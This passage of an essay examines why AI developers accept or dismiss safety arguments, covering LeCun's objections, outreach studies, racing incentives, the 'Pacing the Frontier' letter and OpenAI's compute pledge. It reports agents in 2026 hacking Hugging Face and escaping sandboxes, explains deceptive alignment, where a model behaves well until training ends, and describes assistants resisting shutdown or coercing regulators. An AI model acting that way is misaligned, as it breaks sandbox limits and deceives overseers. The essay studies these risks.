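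LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with a Google executive, he argues that large language models won't get there. He says they can't plan properly because they lack a "world model", a way to predict how their actions will change the world. He thinks the field still needs several conceptual breakthroughs. He expects AI systems to act like a staff of assistants even when they are better at research than scientists, and says that "we will still be their boss".

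Yann LeCun gave further reasons in Seoul in October 2026, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge. He argued that because progress comes gradually and in many fields, an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

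Defenders of the safety argument have good replies to each of these points. Mathematics and software make up much of AI research, so systems that are good at both could help find the breakthroughs LeCun considers missing. When he talks about staying the boss, he assumes what is in dispute, because instrumental convergence gives a capable assistant a reason to resist being overruled or switched off. Jets are safe largely because investigators and regulators spent decades learning from crashes. LeCun's claim depends on proper standards, which defenders doubt AI companies have.

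His objection to language models is therefore mainly an argument about timing. If he is right, developers have longer to prepare, but he still needs a separate reason to think people will stay in control of the systems he expects to replace language models.

### Whether abstract argument is enough

These exchanges stem from a disagreement about method. Barnett and colleagues say the book's approach is closer to theology than science because it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about beings nobody has observed. Such chains are weaker than they look. If an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is only about 33%. Vague words such as "goal" weaken the chain further because their meaning can shift from one step to the next.

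But a 33% chance of extinction, though far lower than the probability in *Everyone Dies*, would still be a very good reason for a developer to change her work. At 50% per step, the chance is about 3%, and few people would board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing. Doubts about abstract argument are a strong reason to reject near-certainty of doom, but a much weaker reason to reject caution. To dismiss the risk altogether, a developer has to believe the probability is tiny, and she has no data from superhuman systems to support that either.

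Defenders add that waiting for direct evidence could mean waiting until it is too late, and that expecting future systems to behave like today's also depends on a theory. Barnett and colleagues accept part of this. They reasonably ask only for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems built before any hostile superintelligence, not for evidence from one.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendly behavior is little evidence of its motives, because companies trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker's homemade cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out the training, since nobody trained the coworker to seem generous.

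One bad conversation can be stronger evidence about a model's alignment than one good conversation, though treating them differently can look unfair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-aligned model misbehaves in 1 conversation in 1,000, and a badly aligned model trained to seem friendly misbehaves in 10 in 1,000. One good conversation hardly helps to tell them apart, while one bad conversation is ten times as likely to come from the badly aligned model. But 1,000 conversations with a single lapse would point to the well-aligned one. Because the rate of misbehavior is what distinguishes the models, each side should say in advance what rate it expects. Barnett and colleagues have a point when they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear predictions of this kind.

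### What the 2026 incidents add

The AI agent incidents of 2026 provide some of the missing evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun dismissed the incident in Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, also blamed bad engineering. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

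LeCun and Jordan may be right about the engineering, but the incident still supports part of the safety argument. If the agents escaped their sandboxes while carrying out their task, that is close to Omohundro's warning that a system with a harmless goal can still act harmfully. The incident doesn't show that AI systems have alien preferences or that developers can't fix such failures.

A better test is whether improved sandboxes make escapes rarer while agents become more capable. That would strengthen the case for learning by trial and error, and continued escapes would weaken it. Both sides could commit to this test now.

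### Telling judgment from motive

A developer who can state a safety argument and identify the step she rejects may still have judged it unfairly, since a good lawyer can do the same for a client. She is more likely to have judged it fairly if she says what evidence would change her mind, holds arguments she likes to the same standard of proof, and answers the argument before discussing the people making it. It also helps to know whether her view stayed the same when her job or shareholdings changed, although someone with a personal stake can still be right.

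Goertzel does well on most of this. He set out the argument himself, conceded that AGI could be catastrophic, and asked readers to send him a better version so he could revise his post. But he wanted rigor from the Institute while relying on intuition for his own claim about stupid goals. In 2012 he said his time was limited and building AGI mattered more than theorizing, which sounds a lot like absorption. A developer can reject an argument for real reasons and then be too busy to reconsider it.

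Barnett and colleagues quote their opponents at length and answer their arguments. They also run a company that would suffer if many people accepted the book's conclusion. And they demand stronger evidence for doom than for the claim that fixing problems one at a time will keep working.

LeCun is the hardest to judge. He gives technical reasons, and in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* a LessWrong writer who disagreed with some of them found him articulate and thoughtful. He also founded a company pursuing an alternative to language models, so his objection to them serves his interests, though that doesn't make it wrong. But he often comments on his opponents' psychology. He told Fridman, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that many "doomers" don't think people are fundamentally good, and he told Forlini that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "deluded".

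He also explains the executives' motives inconsistently. In May 2026, discussing warnings about mass job losses, he said that chief executives had "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful, according to Fortune (2026). In October he told Forlini that their talk of AI killing everyone was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. The executives may be misjudging their own interests, but if self-interest can account for both helpful and harmful publicity, it explains very little. His arguments also don't justify having "zero concerns", given how much he says researchers have yet to discover.

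People who accept the safety argument have motives too. Executives who warn about powerful AI may attract investors and influence regulation. Jordan says young employees who resign over the risk get attention, feel virtuous, and already have their stock options. Safety researchers may have careers and friendships that depend on the danger being real. They should be able to state the best objection to their view and say what would make them less worried.

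Muehlhauser did part of this when he admitted that his institute had never written up its case properly. The commenters did much worse when they told Goertzel that the Institute had proved his project would kill everyone, because no such proof existed.

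## The case that developers will listen to arguments made in their own terms

Some people who do outreach think developers reject safety arguments mainly because of who makes them and how. They expect a researcher to dismiss a stranger who says her work will kill everyone and tells her a story about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. The same researcher might listen to a colleague who starts from a failure she has seen in her own models. This view is more hopeful than the previous two because campaigners can choose their words, examples and speakers, but they can't give developers more free time or make a false premise true.

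### How one bad conversation can spoil the next

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher in Boston, made the argument about tone in reply to a forum post that urged people to get leading AGI researchers to stop. He imagined a campaigner accusing a capability researcher of hastening the apocalypse, and the researcher telling the campaigner to leave her alone. The worst damage comes later, when somebody brings her a better version of the argument and she thinks she has already heard it and it's stupid. If Byrnes is right, rude campaigners use up goodwill that others rely on.

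Byrnes would like top AGI researchers to stop, at least until safety research has advanced. But he thinks the best way to bring that about is to write good teaching material, argue gently and in good faith when the subject comes up, and do research that might make the case more rigorous. He accepts that some reasonable people have worked through all the arguments and still put the chance of doom below 10%, so he doesn't expect this approach to persuade everyone.

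He offered no data, and the known cases are mixed. The abuse that prompted Ben Goertzel's "Scary Idea" essay fits the prediction, but Goertzel was still willing to listen to someone more courteous, and later debated the Singularity Institute's director at length.

The forum post also described a more direct approach. Its author went into the chat server of EleutherAI, a group that releases large language models openly, and argued politely for about an hour that the group's research was bringing dangerous AI closer. By the author's account, some members conceded that publishing one technique had been a bad idea, and some admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing cool results. Byrnes thought this probably went well because the members already believed AGI was dangerous. That suggests criticizing developers' work is less risky once they believe AGI is dangerous, and that gentleness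 matters most before then.

Staying friendly can also discourage safety advocates from pressing for slower progress. One reason people give for not doing so, according to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is that capability researchers are good friends of the safety community and agitating against their work would feel like a betrayal. If safety advocates keep their friends in the AI companies only by never asking them to slow down, those friendships do little to help them argue for slowing down.

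One commenter on the forum post had argued for years against calling for bans. Governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though nearly all climate scientists agree that they cause harm. The commenter compared AI to a situation where the only recognized experts on fossil fuels work for oil companies, and concluded that campaigners should avoid antagonizing the industry and try to convince the people inside it. The commenter gave up this position partly because AGI now seemed likely around 2030 instead of 2040, which left less time for persuasion.

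### What Hobbhahn learned from academics

The most detailed account of trying this approach is Marius Hobbhahn's *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), which he wrote as a doctoral student in Tübingen. He estimated that he had 100 to 200 conversations, mostly with other doctoral students, counting everything from short chats at a poster to invited talks.

Most people were more open than he had expected. He did best when he began with a technical problem, such as how little anyone knows about what happens inside a neural network. Academics took papers seriously, even ones without peer review, but usually not blog posts. He also found it better to explain why some people worry than to try to convert anyone. It helped to suggest a safety problem close to the listener's research. For someone working on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding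 them, that might be designing better rewards.

Hobbhahn's conversations went badly when he opened with extinction. Listeners tended to think he was using an enormous imagined loss to make them act on a tiny probability, or showing off. He had some sympathy with them, because he is skeptical himself when people say that fertilizer will end civilization and he can't picture how it would happen. Many listeners also thought "AI safety" meant fairness or self-driving cars, and found it much easier to believe that a government would use AI for surveillance than that a system would have the wrong goals.

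Professors and postdocs were the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful of professors. When a reader asked which senior academics had taken him seriously, he said it seemed to depend strongly on whether they expected AI to transform the world soon. This counts against the view that presentation is the obstacle, because how soon AI will become powerful is a question of fact that better wording won't settle.

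Hobbhahn's conversations also produced much more interest than action. Even people who agreed that the problem was very big, and knew how they could help, rarely changed what they did. Many preferred to redescribe their existing research to sound like safety work, which he admits he had done too. Switching fields was risky for them, since they needed publications and many academics didn't take AI safety seriously. Still, he knows of people who went into safety after talking to him.

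His only figure is for a different audience. He wrote in a later comment that he had since been talking more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and guessed that fewer than one in ten had meaningfully changed their actions or started to spread the message. His word for academics, "rarely", doesn't suggest a higher rate.

These are only Hobbhahn's impressions, and people who stop at a poster that says "questions welcome" are probably more curious than most. AI systems improved a great deal over the same years and he became more senior, so he can't tell how much of his growing success came from a better pitch. Still, his account is good evidence that many young researchers will listen to a safety argument if someone explains it well, but it gives little reason to expect them to change their work afterwards.

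### Two researchers write for their colleagues

Jacob Steinhardt, who runs a machine learning lab at Berkeley, tried to reach his colleagues with a series of blog posts in 2022. He distinguished two ways of thinking about the risks. People who take the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and rely on thought experiments that seem implausible given today's systems.

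Engineers and philosophers both worry about AI systems with the wrong objectives. Engineers point to Facebook's recommendation system, and philosophers to arguments like those in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But they disagree about which problems matter most. To an engineer, a self-driving car that fails in unfamiliar conditions is an important safety problem. A philosopher may expect more training data to fix it, and worry instead about situations in which people couldn't supply the right data even in principle.

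Steinhardt came from the engineering side and thought the typical machine learning researcher had about zero sympathy for philosophy. He argued that engineers should take thought experiments seriously for engineering reasons. Machine learning systems have repeatedly gained new kinds of ability as they grew, so the field's own record suggests that future systems will do things current ones can't. In the comments on his post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he guessed that the field relies on about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy when it makes predictions, and said he would prefer a mix closer to even.

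Steinhardt's *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* works through a thought experiment known as deceptive alignment. Suppose a system has a goal of its own, plans ahead, and understands that training will alter it if it behaves in ways its trainers don't want. Its best plan is to do what they want until training ends and then pursue its own goal, so it would look aligned throughout training. Steinhardt wrote that this first struck him as crazy, because the systems he knew were bad at long-term planning, but he then reflected that planning could emerge as systems grew, even if nobody designed it.

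It still wasn't clear to Steinhardt why training would produce a system with such a goal, and he thought complex stories about the future were almost always wrong. These doubts didn't reassure him much, because something similar could happen anyway. He compared the situation to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, where 56 layers of uranium did nothing and a 57th would start a self-sustaining reaction. Fermi had a theory that predicted the threshold and instruments to watch for it, and AI developers have neither. Steinhardt suggested practical work, such as studying what networks represent internally and checking whether larger models behave worse in unfamiliar situations.

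One reader still objected that "sci-fi scenario discussions" like these were getting too much attention, and that the argument was too far from real systems to be convincing.

Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, wrote *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who build systems that handle human language. He began with a problem inside their field. Researchers tired of hype had started to understate what their systems could do, and some of their claims about the systems' limits were misleading or false. He argued that this damaged their credibility when they tried to deal with present harms, such as biased resume screening, and left them less able to prepare for the potentially enormous effects of later advances.

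When Bowman shared the paper on an alignment forum, he called it an attempt to introduce NLP researchers to concerns about AI risk and described its argument as slightly odd. He had gathered from a few conversations at conferences that a large majority of active researchers either had never heard the safety arguments or didn't realize they were relevant to language models.

His second attempt, an essay in 2022, was much more direct. It described the risk as potentially catastrophic and explained instrumental convergence with the example of a system told to make a product as profitable as possible, which would do better if it could coerce customers and overpower regulators. Bowman assured readers that they could take the risk seriously without joining any of the movements associated with AI safety. He then listed open problems that looked like ordinary NLP research, employers who were hiring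 and a funder they could approach. He also announced a new alignment group at the university and led it until 2024. According to Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, he now works on technical safety at Anthropic.

### The readings pilot

Both men's writing went into a small test that Vael Gates and Collin Burns published in December 2022. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, recruited randomly selected authors from the 2021 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences. About 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety, which the organizers expected to take three and a half hours. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three ratings gave this order, from most to least preferred:

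1. Jacob Steinhardt's introduction to his series and its first three posts
2. Gates's talk about interviews with roughly 100 AI researchers
3. Sam Bowman's 2022 essay
4. An essay by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, on common arguments about alignment
5. A short 2014 essay by Stuart Russell
6. A talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on work in his field
7. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning
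8. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from AI that seeks power

Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking, slightly above Gates's talk at 5.4, and a reader calculated that a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 29% of the time. The contrast between the top and bottom of the list is more informative. In written comments, participants repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. They asked for empirical evidence and for material that was "realistic" and not "speculative".

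Gates and Burns thought the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were great, and knew they were popular in effective altruism, the movement many safety advocates come from. They concluded that what works for that audience may not work for machine learning researchers, who needed more short technical primers and more problems they could start on immediately.

Participants could see who had written each piece, so it's hard to tell whether they were responding to the argument or to its author. One commenter suspected that researchers call an idea deep when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it comes from a stranger. The commenter suggested swapping the names to test this, but Gates doubted there would be enough time, money or access to do it. Prestige seems to have helped in the past. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* credits a handful of established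 academics, including Russell and Bostrom, with bringing alignment to mainstream machine learning researchers.

But the ranking doesn't follow prestige very closely. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, came fifth, while Gates, who isn't an AI researcher, came second. Participants probably knew that Gates was running the survey and would pay them. That may have made them kinder, although Gates found them quite willing to criticize.

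The fixed order may also have affected the results. Carlsmith's talk came straight after Steinhardt's more cautious posts, and might have seemed less speculative to someone who hadn't just read them. Tiredness doesn't explain the results, since Gates's talk came after about two and a half hours of other material.

### Liking a text and being persuaded by it

The main criticism of the pilot is that it did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 developers finish a mild essay and two come to believe the safety argument, while only 30 finish a blunt one and six come to believe it. The blunt essay would persuade three times as many people even though the mild one would get better ratings.

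Several commenters thought something like this had happened. Steinhardt's posts ranked first and discussed catastrophe the least. One commenter pointed out that an article with nothing about AI risk could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read the posts and carry on with her career as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn the basic arguments for catastrophic risk.

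The criticism is slightly overstated, because the last post participants read is largely about deceptive alignment. But Steinhardt never claims there that AI could wipe out humanity, and he asks for little beyond an interest in certain research topics. In his posts, he gives some of the premises of a safety argument and leaves readers to draw the conclusion.

Many developers will find a text alarmist and may stop reading if it states the conclusion, but if the writer leaves it out, they may enjoy the text without ever encountering the argument. Some of the complaints in the pilot were about the conclusion itself. Better examples won't satisfy a reader who dislikes any focus on existential risk, unless they change her mind about the risk.

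The ranking suggests that the dilemma isn't as bad as it looks. Gates's talk was about alignment and existential risk throughout, and Bowman warned of catastrophe in his essay and asked researchers to work on preventing it, yet the two came second and third. Gates could answer the objections that researchers had raised in the interviews, and Bowman used his readers' own systems as examples. But Bowman's request was fairly easy to accept, since he wanted his readers to do safety research rather than stop AI research altogether. The pilot doesn't show how researchers would have rated an equally well-made case for stopping.

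In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) used the vocabulary of deep learning to argue that AGI trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively. ICLR accepted the paper. That doesn't mean the reviewers were convinced, but it does show that a full version of the argument can pass peer review at one of the field's main conferences.

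A writer can therefore change the vocabulary, examples, length and speaker without losing the argument, as long as she keeps the conclusion and the steps that lead to it. She can check whether readers understood the argument by asking them to state it afterwards. The pilot could have included this check, along with a question about how far each piece had changed readers' views.

Writers also have better material than they did in 2022, because the agent incidents of 2026 provide some of the evidence that participants asked for. This evidence won't persuade everyone, as LeCun's and Jordan's reactions show.

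The mild essay may still be useful. One commenter argued that it might get researchers thinking about the subject, so that months later they would be more receptive to arguments about extinction or even reinvent them. This idea is plausible but convenient, because it lets a writer count a text as a success when it hasn't yet changed any reader's mind. The pilot collected no data that could test it, so it would be worth contacting the readers again after six months.

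Another commenter objected that looking for the best framing assumes the arguments are correct and only their presentation is at fault, when many participants seemed to know the basic arguments but not accept them. Gates pointed to the interview research as an attempt to find out why, and added that researchers may have different goals. Working on AI could be rational for someone who mainly looks after her own interests, even if the risk is high.

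### Whether softening the message is honest

The person who suggested starting with uncontroversial material had compared the method to a type of propaganda, which alarmed another commenter in the same discussion. The commenter replied that such techniques work as well for false conclusions as for true ones. If safety advocates choose arguments because they convince people, the commenter warned, their success won't show whether they are right, so they should discard any argument that would be just as persuasive if it were false.

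The first commenter removed the comparison and defended the method. Nobody had suggested saying anything untrue, and people who think AI poses no existential risk would be welcome to use the same approach on safety advocates. Drawing someone's attention to a topic also leaves her free to disagree, which may be more respectful than pushing her towards a conclusion.

Some campaigners for a halt to AGI say that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. That standard rules out calling for modest measures while privately wanting a halt and letting everyone assume otherwise. A speaker may still explain interpretability before raising the risk of extinction, provided she does get to extinction or says plainly what she thinks when someone asks.

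A reader raised a version of this objection with Hobbhahn, saying that leaving existential risk out of a presentation on AI safety would keep people's misunderstandings alive. Hobbhahn answered that he only advised against starting with it, and that many of his conversations did reach the subject after about thirty minutes. That seems honest enough in a conversation, where the listener can ask what the speaker really believes, but an essay that never gets to existential risk is harder to defend.

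Bowman's 2021 paper is a borderline case. An NLP researcher who found his forum post might feel that he had used a paper about credibility to steer her towards something else. But he had stated his purpose publicly, and the abstract mentions the enormous effects that future systems might have.

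## The case that competition and employers decide, whatever developers believe

Some people think it hardly matters whether developers listen to safety arguments. A developer can believe the arguments and still spend the next day making a model more capable, because she doesn't set the pace at her company or its rivals. If she refuses to do the work, her manager can give it to someone else, and a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't.

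The campaign group PauseAI holds a version of this view. Its *Theory of Change* says that staff at AI companies tend to understand the risks but have strong incentives to work on capabilities instead of safety. From outside, such developers look just like absorbed ones, since both keep building. But developers kept from acting on safety concerns only by competition should welcome a rule that slows every company at once, while absorbed developers should see it as an obstacle to their work.

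### A race that neither company wants

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but any company that slows down alone risks defeat.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two companies, A and B, share a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, each earns 50. If one races while the other slows, the racer earns 80 and the other earns 20. Each company also expects to lose something from a possible catastrophe: 10 if both slow, 20 if one races and 30 if both race. Subtracting the expected loss from the earnings gives these payoffs:

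| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

If B slows, A gets 60 by racing and 40 by slowing. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and nothing by slowing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 20, when each would have had 40 if both had slowed.

Persuading both companies that the danger is real may not help. In the table, a company that races gains 30 in extra sales and adds 10 to what each company expects to lose. If racing added 25 instead, both companies would have more to gain from slowing down together, but both would still race. A would slow down alone only if its own racing added more than 30 to its expected loss. Leaders can become much more worried without changing their plans, but leaders who were worried enough would stop racing whatever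 their rivals did. So "whatever developers believe" is an overstatement, at least for the few people who decide what a company does.

A penalty could also make slowing the better choice. Racing always gains a company 20 in this example, so the expected penalty must be more than 20. If the fine is 50, inspectors must catch more than 40% of offenders. This is why people who want a slowdown talk so much about verification. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance for confirming that a slowdown is happening and holding every company to the same rules.

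Repetition can also discourage racing, if the companies expect the contest to last. Suppose a company that races once will face a racing rival in every later round. It gains 20 now and loses 20 in each later round, so racing leaves it better off only if it expects less than one more round on average. A company that expects automated AI research to settle the contest soon has little reason to care about later rounds.

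Companies also consider only their own losses, although a catastrophe would do far more harm to everyone else. Making them liable for that harm would raise the cost of racing, but liability only works for disasters after which lawsuits are still possible.

If A slows down while B races, A gives up 20, but everyone's expected loss falls from 30 to 20, so the table doesn't support the claim that slowing down alone is futile. The better argument for racing is that the danger depends on who is ahead, so a careful company that slows down lets a careless one lead. That could be true, but every company can say it about its rivals.

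Some safety work may not be part of the dilemma. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI companies invest far too little in alignment and safety even for their own interests, and would probably sell more if they invested more. If so, competition can't explain why they invest so little.

Similar reasoning applies to a single employee. Suppose an engineer's work would bring a release forward by ten days, and her replacement's work would bring it forward by eight. If she refuses to do the work, she delays the release by two days and may lose her job. Her refusal achieves slightly more than this, because the replacement has to leave some other project, perhaps at a rival. But unless she is very hard to replace, the effect is small.

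### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, employees of several competing AI companies publicly said they were caught in this trap. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organize the employees' statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. But it says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...", and nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop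 those technical and governance tools.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time, or say what the tools should be, what should trigger their use or who should decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that evening, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. thezvi reported 1,224 signatories the next day, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

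Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The term "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, a member of OpenAI's safety staff, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter she later wrote with her colleagues Korbak and Balesni. So at those two companies, at least, employees who supported the statement were not defying their employers.

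Critics doubted the companies' motives. "They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Others suspected that the big companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, answered that every signatory he knew was sincere. He suggested in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) that the suspicion came partly from fear, because it would be disturbing if people really believed things were this serious.

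The signatories can be sincere even if the companies are self-interested. In the payoff table, an agreement to slow down doubles what each company gets, so a company that cared only about its own payoff would also endorse one. Sinofsky's point has some force against Amodei, who could slow Anthropic down and would have to accept the consequences, but almost none against an engineer who can only stop doing her own job.

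The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if US companies paced themselves. O'Callahan replied that a slowdown is also in China's interest, and that people had to try to build a trustworthy agreement, though it would be very difficult. He added that the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so others would notice if they stopped. That is useful, but outsiders can learn little from published weights about what a company is training in private.

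Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticized the statement clause by clause in a response that thezvi reprinted. He called the statement progress and liked its open admission that AI research might soon be automated, but thought it was "still softpedaling". According to the opening sentence, AI could help create a dramatically better future, but this is "not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed that way about its safety.

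He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He thought the public would take it to mean today's problems, such as models that break out of test environments, while the signatories could privately mean the end of humanity. He saw little use in security measures or oversight once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. In his version, society may need the option to stop before automated AI research "accelerates out of control".

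thezvi preferred Soares's wording but thought the word "stop" would have cost the organizers many signatures. He was probably right, since several signatories oppose stopping. But as with the 2015 open letter, the vagueness that attracted signatures also made each one weaker evidence of belief. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expects good outcomes but takes the chance of catastrophe seriously. By contrast, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called the industry's effort to build things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal".

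### How many developers signed

Andrew Trask, who founded the privacy nonprofit OpenMined, compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. On the evening of 28 July he got these shares, which thezvi also reprinted:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
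| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The employee figures include salespeople, recruiters, lawyers and everyone else with a profile, so these are not shares of developers. If 40% of the Anthropic employees were developers and only developers signed, about 25% of the developers would have signed. The Google figure is even harder to interpret. Google has far more than 10,219 employees, so the number presumably covers little more than its AI division, but some signatories work elsewhere in Google, including one in its cloud business.

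Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the statement, found it too weak, worried about their jobs or never seen it. About a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names. The gap between Anthropic and the others could reflect whom Anthropic hires as much as what its employees have learned there.

Signing probably took more independence at Meta. On the day the company's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web. Meta's 62 signatures are few, but harder to explain as loyalty to an employer.

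Job titles give a rough idea of how many signatories build models. Of the 867 people named on the first day, about 43 have titles in safety or alignment, and about 44 have titles that involve making models more capable, such as pretraining or reinforcement learning. The other 780 or so have other titles or none. If half of them are developers, also split about evenly between safety and capability work, then about 240 named signatories would do each kind of work. AI companies employ many more people to build models than to make them safe, so equal numbers would mean that safety staff were much more likely to sign.

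This is a loose estimate because many people at these companies have the title "Member of Technical Staff", whatever they do. Jan Leike, one of the best-known alignment researchers, is listed only as an Anthropic employee. Nicholas Joseph is listed as a member of technical staff, but he explains in his comment that he leads Anthropic's pretraining, the work that produces the base models behind Claude. He writes that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society and that it would be prudent to be able to slow down.

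This view describes people like Joseph and some of his fellow signatories. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

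Penington's remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that absorbed developers can't take in the warnings. He describes wanting his own field to progress more slowly, and apparently no longer trusts success to be good news. But none of these comments proves that competition keeps the people who made them at work. They may also enjoy the research, need the salary, or think that careful people should stay. A promise to stop certain work once a verified agreement was in place would be better evidence than a comment, because it would commit them to giving something up.

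### OpenAI's compute pledge

Competition limits what a company can do, and the company limits what its employees can do. These limits are easy to confuse, because an executive who doesn't want to spend money on safety can blame rivals.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Developers who believed the safety argument had close to ideal conditions: senior leaders, a public promise and a large share of the resource that AI research needs most.

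In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership for some time about its core priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that it had never come close to getting 20%, and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

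Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied for himself and Altman, defending the company's whole strategy. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, he wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and called for international governance before that was popular, and had helped pioneer ways of testing AI systems for catastrophic risks.

OpenAI could fairly say that it had promised the compute over four years and that only ten months had passed. But it would hardly have broken up the team if it meant to make up the shortfall later. No outsider could enforce the promise.

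Competition is only part of the explanation. Chips in use for alignment research can't also train or run products, so OpenAI would have lost some ground to rivals by keeping the promise. But its leaders knew about those rivals when they made the promise, and they could have kept it without stopping capability work. They seem to have decided that other uses mattered more. Leike had listened to the safety argument, believed it and led the team meant to act on it, but he still needed OpenAI's permission to use the chips.

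Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks. He could continue doing alignment research there, but Anthropic also builds frontier models. Employees who want to leave over safety and keep working with the most capable systems have few options besides joining a rival.

Until May 2024, OpenAI also used its exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticize the company. After journalists reported this, Altman apologized and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left over safety, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI trying to publish research about AGI's risks, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

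### The October 2026 dismissals

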